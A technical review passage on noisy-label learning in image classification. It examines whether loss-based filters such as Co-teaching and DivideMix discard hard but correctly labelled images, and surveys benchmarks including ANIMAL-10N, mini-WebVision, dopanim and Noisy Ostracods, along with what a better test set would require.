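ANIMAL-10N seems to have no public annotation of subpopulations. WebVision's images can be grouped by source website and search query, but these groupings are poor substitutes for features such as age or lighting. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medical imaging, where the failures that matter don't always match the information developers have. Hidden failures on either benchmark are therefore inferred from other datasets.

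In ANIMAL-10N, some kinds of image very likely have a noise rate well above 8%, because some photographs must have been harder to label than others. It is much less certain that any sizeable group has mostly wrong labels, because the students had an hour's training and some of the pairs are easy to tell apart. But the CIFAR-100 mountains lost 17 points with only a quarter of their labels wrong, so a classifier could do badly on a group whose labels are mostly right. Methods that discard images with high losses could make the classifier even worse on such a group by removing its correctly labelled images.

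The example also roughly fits mini-WebVision, although most of the dataset's label errors are open-set. In the hand check, 70.3% of the images had correct labels and 5.3% belonged to another of the 50 classes. So about 7% of the images that belong to any of the classes are mislabelled, close to the 8% in the example.

Mini-WebVision's test sets are too small to reveal a group within one class on which a classifier fails. A group that makes up a tenth of a class has about five test images, so a single image changes the measured accuracy on that group by 20 points. A network that misclassified the five or so correctly labelled goldfinches in the ILSVRC12 validation set, but called everything else in the class "goldfinch", would still score 90% on the class. Those errors would lower its overall accuracy on the 2,500 test images by only 0.2 points.

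## Do methods that filter out wrong labels also discard hard but correct examples?

Many of these methods discard hard but correct examples because they use high loss as a sign that a label is wrong. A filter that removes a photo of a coyote labelled "wolf" will usually also remove a photo of an unusual wolf whose loss is just as high.

### How small-loss selection works

Small-loss selection treats the training images that the network fits easily as correctly labelled. It depends on networks learning shared patterns before they memorise individual labels. The network therefore first trains on all the images for a short warm-up, which lasts 30 epochs in Pan and colleagues' experiments. By then it should recognise ordinary wolves but not have memorised many wrong labels. The method then computes each image's loss and splits the images into a low-loss and a high-loss group.

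The simplest split drops a fixed share of each training batch. Co-teaching phases this in, so that at epoch t it drops the share

$$\min\left(\frac{t}{t_w}\,\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\right)$$

where ε is the estimated noise rate and $t_w$ the length of the warm-up. With ε = 8% and a warm-up of 30 epochs, it drops 4% at epoch 15 and 8% from epoch 30 onwards. Sun and colleagues object that batches differ in how many wrong labels they contain. At 8% noise, a random batch of 128 images has about ten wrong labels on average, but four or sixteen would not be unusual.

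DivideMix instead looks at the losses of the whole training set and fits a two-component mixture to them. This means finding the two bell curves, one centred on low losses and one on high losses, that together best describe how the losses are distributed. The probability that an image with loss ℓ belongs to the low-loss curve is

$$P(\text{low} \mid \ell) = \frac{\pi_1 N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1 N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \pi_2 N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

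where N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π is the share of images under it. The method keeps images whose probability is above a threshold. Pan and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99.

Here is an invented example with six images, all labelled "wolf":

| Image | Probability given to "wolf" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adult wolf in full sun | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Adult wolf on snow | 0.90 | 0.11 |
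| Howling wolf | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Wolf in long grass | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Coyote (wrong label) | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| Wolf pup at dusk | 0.10 | 2.30 |

No threshold on these losses removes the mislabeled coyote and keeps the correctly labeled pup, because the pup has the higher loss. One label in six is wrong. If a method uses that noise rate to drop one image, it will drop the pup and keep the coyote, and if it drops two, it will drop both. A mixture model fitted to the losses would center one component near 0.2 and the other near 2.2, and would also reject both images.

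Some methods, such as Co-teaching, leave the high-loss images out of training. Others, including DivideMix, keep these images but replace their labels with the network's predictions. This would help with the coyote if the network classifies it correctly. But if the network also classifies the pup as a coyote, relabelling replaces a correct label with a wrong one, which is worse than dropping the image.

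### How many correct labels do filters remove?

On datasets whose true labels are known, filters can discard many correctly labeled examples. Pan and colleagues applied a mixture-based filter to CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. Of the labels it kept, 99.9% were correct, but it kept only 71% of the correct labels.

*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) counted hard examples in UPMC-Food101, a collection of food photographs with text, after adding 50% instance-dependent noise. It defined hard examples as correctly labelled examples with a loss above the median of the whole training set. By this definition, 11% of the correctly labelled examples were hard. A filter that kept only the half of the training set with the lowest losses would discard all the hard examples. If exactly half the labels were wrong, about 11% of the labels it kept would be wrong.

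Such averages can hide the loss of a whole class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from a filtered dataset. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* reports such a loss in DermaMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion images, with 20% instance-dependent noise. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image in two minority classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. The correctly labelled images in those classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. In another class, Co-teaching kept almost all the correct labels and reached high accuracy.

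### Making hard and mislabelled images separately

In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) varied difficulty and label noise independently in a controlled experiment. They gave each of TinyImageNet's 200 classes one of five difficulty levels and one of five noise rates, from 0% to 40%. Each combination covered eight classes, and about 20% of all labels were wrong.

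They made images hard in three ways, each in its own dataset. In the first, the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many images as the easiest (25 versus 400, judging by the size of the dataset). In the second, all classes were the same size, but the easy ones consisted mostly of altered copies of a few pictures, while every picture in the hardest classes was different. In the third, they changed the pixels slightly to bring an image closer to the point where an accurate network would change its answer.

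Loss rose with both difficulty and noise, so it could not be used to separate hard images from mislabelled ones, and neither could most of the other signals tested. The exception was the distance between an image's features (the network's internal description of it) and the average features of all images with the same label. This distance rose with noise but not with difficulty. It was measured midway through training, when the network first got half of the training labels right, because hard and mislabelled images differed most at that stage. A proposed explanation is that the features of hard images move closer together as the network learns, while a mislabelled image still looks unlike the rest of its assigned class.

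Their filter combines this distance with the share of epochs in which the network's prediction matched the label, which separates easy images from the rest. It fits a mixture with three components (easy, hard and mislabelled) and removes only the mislabelled images. With two components, many hard and mislabelled images ended up in the same component.

The results for the dataset with rare classes were:

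| Filter | Images kept | Mislabelled images removed | Hard images kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss below the median | 15,500 | 69% | 3% | 25.8% |
| Mixture fitted to final losses | 29,100 | 10% | 57% | 31.1% |
| Mixture fitted to losses summed over training | 25,600 | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| Feature distance and accuracy over training | 25,700 | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |

The value of keeping hard images is clearest in the last two rows, because both filters kept about the same number of images. The new filter left more wrong labels in the training set (17% against 12%), yet the network trained on that set was 4.6 points more accurate. The hardest level covers 40 of the 200 classes, which make up a fifth of the balanced test set. If a filter removes nearly all the training images for these classes, the network will misclassify much of that fifth.

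The mixture fitted to summed losses did slightly better on the other two kinds of difficulty, with 45.6% against 45.4% and 50.7% against 49.8%. It also removed more of the mislabelled images in both cases. The second row of the table may be unfair to methods such as DivideMix, because Forouzesh and Thiran used losses from the end of a 200-epoch run, when the network had had time to memorise many wrong labels.

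The distance signal may also work less well on ANIMAL-10N. In the experiment, wrong labels were random, so a mislabelled image usually looked unlike its assigned class. But a coyote that a student mistook for a wolf probably looks like a wolf, so its features may lie close to the wolf average.

The filter's results on ANIMAL-10N fit this concern but do not confirm it. Test accuracy was 83.11% with the filter and 83.05% with the mixture fitted to final losses. The difference is three of the 5,000 test images, well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10N, which also has human errors, the filter reached 89.90% and the mixture 85.87%. The filter removed only 3.3% of ANIMAL-10N's training images, or about 1,650. If 8% of the labels are wrong, about 2,350 wrong labels would remain even if every removed image was mislabeled.

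### Tracking confidence instead of loss

Pan and colleagues tried to rescue hard images by following the network's confidence, the probability it gives to a class, over many epochs. Because correct labels dominate early training, confidence in the true class tends to rise fastest, even for an image on which it is still low. For each class c other than the label, the method records the gap

$$d_c(t) = p_{\text{label}}(t) - p_c(t)$$

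at every epoch t, and keeps the image if all the gaps tend to rise.

Suppose that, for the wolf pup with a loss of 2.30, the network's confidence in "coyote" rose to 0.95 in the first few epochs and then fell to 0.85, while its confidence in "wolf" rose from 0.02 to 0.10. The gap, which is confidence in "wolf" minus confidence in "coyote", rose from −0.93 to −0.75, so the method may keep the pup even though its loss is still high. For the mislabelled coyote, confidence in "coyote" should rise faster than confidence in "wolf", so the gap should fall.

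The method uses the Mann–Kendall test to decide whether an image's gap is rising. The test compares the gap at every epoch with the gap at every earlier one, which makes 435 pairs over thirty epochs. At the paper's significance level of 1%, an image passes if its gap is larger at the later epoch in at least 284 of those pairs, assuming no ties. The method then adds the images that pass to those an ordinary filter has already selected.

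On CIFAR-100, this recovered many correct labels, which raised recall (the share of correct labels that are kept), but it slightly lowered precision (the share of kept labels that are correct).

| Noise | Filter | Precision | Recall | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | Mixture | 99.9% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| 20% symmetric | Mixture + confidence tracking | 99.7% | 83.4% | 71.4% |
| 40% flips between similar classes | Mixture | 98.6% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
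| 40% flips between similar classes | Mixture + confidence tracking | 96.5% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| 40% human errors | Mixture | 89.5% | 72.8% | 60.2% |
| 40% human errors | Mixture + confidence tracking | 87.0% | 84.6% | 62.7% |

With human errors, these figures imply that confidence tracking added about three correct labels for every wrong one. Only about a third of the labels the mixture had rejected were correct, so confidence tracking did much better than chance.

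On mini-WebVision, adding confidence tracking to DivideMix raised accuracy from 77.44% to 78.12% on the WebVision validation set and from 74.72% to 75.23% on ILSVRC12. That is 17 and 13 more images classified correctly out of 2,500. Adding it to three other methods produced gains of zero to 0.9 points. It is encouraging that accuracy never fell, but the gains are small, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they came from hard images.

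The method assumes that images are more likely to have their true label than any other. In a recognisable group with mostly wrong labels, such as the pups with 53% noise, confidence would probably rise fastest for the wrong class. The method would then tend to keep the mislabelled pups and not help the correctly labelled ones.

### Errors concentrated in small groups

Jo and colleagues tested this kind of concentration on two datasets, with noise rates of up to 60% in minority groups and no added noise elsewhere. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair. The minority group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

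The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. KNN-RAD, the earlier method, corrects labels by comparing similar images. POTER, the team's own method, gives more weight to training images that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set.

| Noise | Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, KNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
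| 10% symmetric | 82.4% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| 30% symmetric | 68.9% | 85.3% | 70.2% | 78.2% |
| 10% in minority groups only | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 30% in minority groups only | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 60% in minority groups only | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, 60% noise in the minority groups produces about 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set, yet KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5%. At 30% noise, KNN-RAD's scores differed by less than four points between noise confined to the minority groups (about 72 wrong labels) and symmetric noise (about 1,440). The overall noise rate therefore poorly predicts the harm to the worst group. The extra errors mattered more for POTER on CelebA, where it scored 9.4 points lower with symmetric noise than with minority-group noise.

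This noise is also injected. Jo and colleagues chose the groups and flipped labels at random within them, so the experiment shows what concentrated errors can do but not how often they occur. It didn't include small-loss filters such as Co-teaching or DivideMix.

Some of the other methods in their comparison use high losses in the opposite way. JTT, for example, gives extra weight to images that a first network gets wrong, on the assumption that many belong to neglected groups. In results that Jo and colleagues took from an earlier paper, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% without added noise to 2.7% with 30% symmetric noise, presumably because it gave extra weight to mislabelled images too. A small-loss filter would avoid that mistake but would probably discard many of the images JTT is meant to find.

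Small-loss selection could even keep wrong labels. If a network has learned to judge birds by their background, a waterbird on land has a high loss when its label is correct and a low loss when its label is "landbird". Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* that wrong labels which a network predicts early in training are particularly harmful. Small-loss selection tends to keep these labels.

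### The case for filtering

Filtering can still be worthwhile when it discards many correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, the mixture discarded 29% of the correct labels, but Pan and colleagues' network scored 69.6%, compared with 61.4% for plain training. With human labeling errors, the scores were 60.2% and 52.8%. Many of the discarded images were probably similar to others that remained. On WebVision and ANIMAL-10N, the leading methods that filter or relabel images also score well above plain training, though part of that lead comes from better training settings.

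Filtering can do more harm than good when few labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the same filter lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 92.9%. Confidence tracking recovered less than half of the loss.

Relabelling high-loss images is a better defence than dropping them, because the network can still learn from them. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compared three rules for selecting part of CIFAR-10's training set after adding label noise. The mixture-based rule chose the cleanest images, with only 0.05% wrong labels, but gave the lowest accuracy (77.4%). The rule with the highest accuracy (81.9%) chose images with 7.2% wrong labels. Full DivideMix, which uses the same kind of mixture but keeps the high-loss images without their labels, reached 83.7%. Using the rejected images therefore seems to have made up for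 much of the accuracy lost by selecting only clean, easy ones.

The evidence from ANIMAL-10N is less favourable. Forouzesh and Thiran also trained networks that used the rejected images without their labels. With their own filter, these networks reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for networks trained without those images. But Forouzesh and Thiran stopped training the networks that used the rejected images early to save computing time, so the comparison is weak evidence of what relabelling could achieve.

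### Why the two benchmarks can't identify the discarded images

Researchers can count the correct labels a filter removed only if they know which training labels are correct. Pan and colleagues could do this for CIFAR-100 because its original labels are available. They reported only test accuracy for mini-WebVision. Forouzesh and Thiran state that they could not calculate how many hard or mislabelled images their filter had found in ANIMAL-10N, because nobody has published true labels for its training images.

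An estimated noise rate can't show how many correctly labeled images a filter discards. Suppose that two filters each remove 4,000 of ANIMAL-10N's 50,000 training images. The first might remove 3,600 images with wrong labels and 400 with correct ones, and the second 2,800 and 1,200. Both totals would match the estimated noise rate of 8%. The hand check of mini-WebVision has the same limitation, since its published counts give the share of wrong labels in three samples but don't identify the wrong labels in the whole training set.

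Test accuracy can't show whether a filter discards hard but correct examples, because it combines the benefit of removing wrong labels with the harm of losing hard images. If 250 of ANIMAL-10N's 5,000 test images are hard and a filter lowers accuracy on them by 20 points, the network loses 50 correct answers. If the filter also raises accuracy on the other 4,750 images by two points, the network gains 95. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.9 points, which hides the loss on hard images.

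Errors in the test labels make that score harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues stopped using Clothing1M as a benchmark after finding wrong labels in its test set, including jackets labelled "hoodie". ANIMAL-10N's test labels probably contain mistakes too, so a network trained with a filter that keeps hard images could lose points for correct answers.

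## What would a test need in order to show what these two cannot?

The test would need true labels for training images, several annotations per image, group labels in the test set, and enough test images in each group. WebVision and ANIMAL-10N lack all four. The closest of the datasets published since is dopanim, which contains images of lookalike animals, but it has no group labels and too few test images for small groups.

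### The requirements

With true labels for training images, researchers can count the correct labels that a filter removes, as Pan and colleagues did on CIFAR-100. They need true labels for only a random sample of the images. They could run a filter on all 50,000 ANIMAL-10N training images and check its decisions on 5,000 of them. At 8% noise, about 4,600 of those would have correct labels, including about 230 images of young animals if 5% of the images show them. If the filter removed 20% of the correct labels, the 95% margin of error would be 1.2 percentage points for all 4,600 and about five points for the young animals.

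With true labels for the whole training set, researchers could also measure how much the wrong labels reduce accuracy. They could train the same network once on the noisy labels and once on the true ones, then see how much of the difference in accuracy a method recovers. On ANIMAL-10N, nobody knows whether correct training labels would raise the best scores by two points or by ten.

Several annotations per image help separate occasional slips from images that most people get wrong. Suppose that annotators mislabel an ordinary wolf 8% of the time and a wolf pup 60% of the time. A single wrong label could come from either. With five independent annotations, three or more would be wrong for only 0.5% of the ordinary wolves but for 68% of the pups. A majority vote would mislabel most of the pups, so the true labels have to come from another source, such as experts.

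Group labels record features such as age or lighting for each test image. Without them, researchers can't calculate a network's accuracy on pups, however reliable the species labels are. Annotators could record these features while checking the species. But someone has to choose the features in advance, and a network may fail on a group nobody thought to list.

### How many test images does a group need?

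The formula for the standard error of overall accuracy also applies to a single group. The 95% margin of error m is about 1.96 standard errors, so a group on which the network's accuracy is a needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

test images.

| Group | Test images | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mini-WebVision class | 50 | 80% | ±11 points |
| 5% of one ANIMAL-10N class | 25 | 70% | ±18 points |
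| 5% of all ten ANIMAL-10N classes together | 250 | 70% | ±5.7 points |
| Size needed for a five-point margin | 323 | 70% | ±5 points |

Pooling the young animals of all ten species gives a usable margin, but it could hide a network that fails only on wolf pups.

Comparing two methods on the same 25 images doesn't help much. The z formula for paired tests is too lenient for such small numbers. Under an exact test, a method that gets right every image the other does must also get at least six more right, a lead of 24 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

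Measured worst-group accuracy is also usually too low when groups are small, because it is the lowest of many noisy measurements. If a network had a true accuracy of 70% on each of 40 groups, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 50% with 25 test images per group and about 64% with 323.

Collecting 323 young animals per species by random sampling would take about 6,460 test images per class, or 64,600 in all, which is more than ANIMAL-10N contains. If researchers looked for young animals deliberately, a test set with 323 young and 323 adult animals of each of the ten species would need only 6,460 images in total. They could still calculate an overall accuracy by weighting the two groups according to how common they are.

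### dopanim: true labels and five annotations per image

The dopanim dataset of Herde and colleagues has 15 classes in four groups of lookalikes: big cats, squirrels, hares and rabbits, and wasps and hornets. The photographs and true labels come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record wildlife and confirm one another's identifications. Twenty student assistants labelled the 10,484 training images without seeing those identifications. They gave about 52,000 annotations, five per image, and about 67% were correct. Most of the errors confused classes within the same group.

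The annotators used sliders to show how likely they thought each species was, so the data also include their uncertainty. They were more often right when they were more certain, although they were overconfident at the top of the scale. Annotators who labelled repeated images consistently tended to be more accurate, as did those who did well on a wildlife quiz.

A test would need to keep each photographer's work in only one of the training, validation and test sets, because people often take several pictures of the same animal. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2025), a collection for recognising individual animals, warns that random splits put such near-copies in both the training and test sets and inflate scores. ANIMAL-10N and WebVision have no comparable protection.

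Herde and colleagues tested methods on seven versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of annotations. For every method, they trained only a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels. One of the methods, annot-mix, comes from the same research group. It estimates how reliable each annotator is on each image and also trains on mixtures of images. These are the average accuracies over ten runs for three of the versions.

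| Annotations used | Correct training labels | Plain training | Annot-mix | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image, a wrong one if available | 22.4% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 87.1% |
| One per image, chosen at random | 67.5% | 71.9% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| All, with a majority vote for plain training | 80.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 87.1% |

With one random annotation per image, wrong labels cost 15.2 points, and annot-mix recovered 6.3 of them.

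The majority vote of five people was still wrong for almost 20% of images. A network trained in the standard way on those votes was less accurate than the votes, whereas one trained on single random annotations was more accurate than the annotations. One likely reason is that voting removes scattered mistakes but leaves the ones that annotators share, which a network can learn.

Herde and colleagues also trained only on images where at least 70% of the annotations agreed. This raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.0% with two random annotations per image, but by only about one percentage point with all the annotations. Since dopanim has true labels, researchers could count how many difficult but correctly labelled images this rule discards.

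The benchmark covers methods that require a record of who gave each annotation, so it doesn't show how DivideMix or SSR+ would perform. Herde and colleagues list adding ordinary noisy-label methods as a possible extension. They also chose the general training settings using true validation labels, which a user with only noisy data would not have. *crowd-hpo* (2025) has since used dopanim in a benchmark for choosing settings with noisy labels.

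The dopanim dataset has true labels and repeated annotations, but its test set has no labels for age or lighting. The files Herde and colleagues released link each image to its iNaturalist record, so researchers could add some groups themselves, such as season or region. The test set has 4,500 images, about 300 per class. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for a whole class is about 4.5 points. A group making up 5% of a class would have only 15 images, and at 70% accuracy its margin of error would be about 23 points.

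The dopanim dataset is also small, and its images are not typical of web searches. A search for "jaguar" may return a car, whereas every dopanim image shows one of the 15 species, so the dataset cannot test methods for handling open-set noise. As with WebVision's human check, the hardest images may also be missing, since volunteers are less likely to agree on the true label of a blurred photograph.

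### Noisy Ostracods: errors found by experts

Ostracods are tiny crustaceans whose shells survive in sediment. *Noisy Ostracods* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents photographs of 71,466 specimens from Hong Kong under 78 genus names. An expert had identified the specimens directly, and a program later matched those records to the photographs. Errors came from similar species, typing mistakes, mismatched records and poor photographs.

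The team checked all 14,320 validation and test images by eye and discussed unclear cases with at least two experts. They found problems with 795 images, or about 5.6%. They deleted 475 that didn't show enough to identify the genus and relabelled the other 320.

The largest genus makes up over 30% of the dataset and has 22,429 times as many images as the smallest, so overall accuracy depends little on the rare genera. The table below also gives the share of each genus's images that the network recognises (recall), averaged over genera. The figures are averages of five runs with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. PLM trains on parts of images to limit the effect of wrong labels.

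| Method | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.8% | 75.2% |
| PLM | 96.7% | 72.8% |
| Dynamic Loss | 96.1% | 73.6% |
| Co-teaching | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | 94.3% | 68.5% |
| DivideMix | 93.1% | 49.6% |

Only PLM and Dynamic Loss beat plain training on accuracy, and Dynamic Loss had the advantage of using the cleaned validation set. No method beat plain training on recall. DivideMix lost less than three points of accuracy but more than 25 points of recall, as would be expected if it treated many images of rare genera as mislabelled. Hu and colleagues mostly used DivideMix's standard settings, so better tuning might have reduced these drops.

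Hu and colleagues also point out that the best plain network had an error rate of 4.0%, below the 5.6% noise rate, and suggest that pretrained networks may already resist real noise. But the 5.6% includes the deleted photographs, which were not in the cleaned test set. Only about 2.3% of the original labels on the remaining images were wrong, so the network was less accurate than the labels it was meant to improve on.

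The most useful finding is that an automatic check missed almost all the errors in a class whose labels were mostly wrong. About 75% of the images labelled "Paradoxostomatid" belonged to other genera. To find errors, the team divided the data into ten parts, trained 14 networks on nine of them and flagged an image in the tenth when fewer than half of the networks predicted its label. This found 92% of the errors in the other classes but only 6% of those in the Paradoxostomatid class. The published rates imply that this class held 189 of the 795 errors. The earlier example of pups with mostly wrong labels was invented, but here the same thing happened to a whole class in a real dataset.

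Ostracods also have natural subpopulations, because they go through up to nine juvenile stages that look different from the adults. Juveniles of two of the genera are often confused, while the adults are easier to tell apart. The labels give genus and species but not growth stage, so the benchmark can't show how accurate a network is on juveniles.

Noisy Ostracods has expert-checked test labels, but only for genera, and Hu and colleagues name the lack of a cleaned training set as its biggest limitation. Each specimen has one original label, but the file names identify the project each image came from. Error rates ranged from 1.2% to 8.3% between projects, even though the same expert supplied the labels. Common genera have plenty of test images, but the rarest in the test set have about one each, because the team put a tenth of each class there. Microscope photographs of shells are also very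 different from web images of animals.

### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Skin photographs from the web provide something closer to group labels. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) re-examined Fitzpatrick17k, which has 16,577 images from two online atlases, with labels for 114 diagnoses and six skin types. Medical crowd workers judged whether each diagnosis was "clearly wrong", averaging about ten votes per image. By this standard, 32% of the diagnosis labels were errors.

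Those judgements are less reliable than the number of votes suggests. Three dermatologists reviewed 400 of the images and often disagreed. Their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 67% of those images. The sample deliberately included many uncertain cases, so agreement over the whole dataset is probably higher. CleanPatrick also marks wrong labels without giving the right ones, so nobody can use it to train a network on corrected labels. It averages 145 images per diagnosis, which leaves only about 24 for each combination of diagnosis and skin type, before any split into training and test sets.

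CleanPatrick is a very hard test of error detection. The best method had an AUC of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5, and Confident Learning, a widely used method, scored 0.48. The best method reached only 0.61 on CIFAR-10N.

Other medical datasets pair ordinary annotations with expert ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* includes DRTiD, which has 3,100 eye photographs labeled both by community health workers and by an expert consensus. DRTiD's 1,100 test images cover five levels of disease, an average of 220 per level. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) uses six datasets in which several people outlined the same structures. It uses one person's outline, chosen at random, as the noisy label and a consensus or expert outline as the clean one. The same design would work for classification, but these six datasets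 test how well a model draws boundaries, not how well it chooses a class.

| Dataset | True labels for training images | Annotations per image | Group labels | Typical test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL-10N | No | 1 | No | 500 |
| Mini-WebVision | No | None (search query) | No | 50 |
| dopanim | Yes | About 5 | No, but linked to time and place | 300 |
| Noisy Ostracods | No | 1 | Project only | From about 1 to over 2,000 |
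| CleanPatrick | Errors marked, not corrected | About 10 votes | Skin type | No fixed test set |

CIFAR-10N also has true labels and three annotations per image, but no labels for subpopulations. Another web dataset that Sun and colleagues use has 3,333 test images for 100 kinds of aircraft, even fewer per class than mini-WebVision.

### Relabel an old dataset or build a new one?

Relabelling 5,000 training and 5,000 test images from ANIMAL-10N or mini-WebVision, with five annotations per image, would take 50,000 annotations, about as many as dopanim took.

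| Project | Images | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled sample of either benchmark (hypothetical) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| dopanim | 10,484 | 52,000 |
| Human check of WebVision by Li and colleagues, first round | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Controlled web noise of Jiang and colleagues | 212,588 | About 800,000 |

Annotations in dopanim took roughly seven or eight seconds on average, so 50,000 would take a little over 100 hours. The true labels would cost more because they need experts. A new dataset can avoid much of that expense by using images that iNaturalist's volunteers have already identified. But relabelling an existing dataset would help interpret years of published results, since researchers who kept their networks' predictions could rescore them without retraining.

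For ANIMAL-10N, the experts would need the original photographs, because the public versions are too small. WebVision's images are larger, and Albert and colleagues have shown that a small team can check 6,000 of them by hand. The published results of a new check should include a verdict for each image, not only the totals.

Substitutes for human label checks take less work, but they tend to misjudge the images that matter for the test. *CleanNet* (2017) had people check 25,000 training labels in Clothing1M, but for WebVision it counted a label as correct if it was among the top five predictions of a network trained on ILSVRC12. This will mark some hard but correctly labeled images as errors, and it can't independently test a network that makes the same mistakes.

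Another way to save money is to use a network to choose which images people recheck. Pal, in *Improving Noisy Fine-Grained Datasets using Active Label Cleaning Framework*, tested this on images of dogs and birds with simulated label errors. The most promising rule gives priority to images whose labels the network rates as improbable, but lowers the priority when the network's prediction is uncertain. This corrected more labels than random checking for the same budget. However, the rule leaves ambiguous images until last, and a network that has learned a consistent mistake won't flag it, as happened with the Paradoxostomatid class. Researchers who want to measure a method's errors would therefore need to check a random sample first, and could then use the ranking to clean the rest.

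Neither kind of relabelling would add test images for rare groups. The 6,460 photographs needed for a five-point margin on young and adult animals could come from iNaturalist, with experts checking the species and age. These photographs would differ somewhat from the search results in ANIMAL-10N, so researchers should compare the young animals with adults from iNaturalist rather than with ANIMAL-10N's test set.
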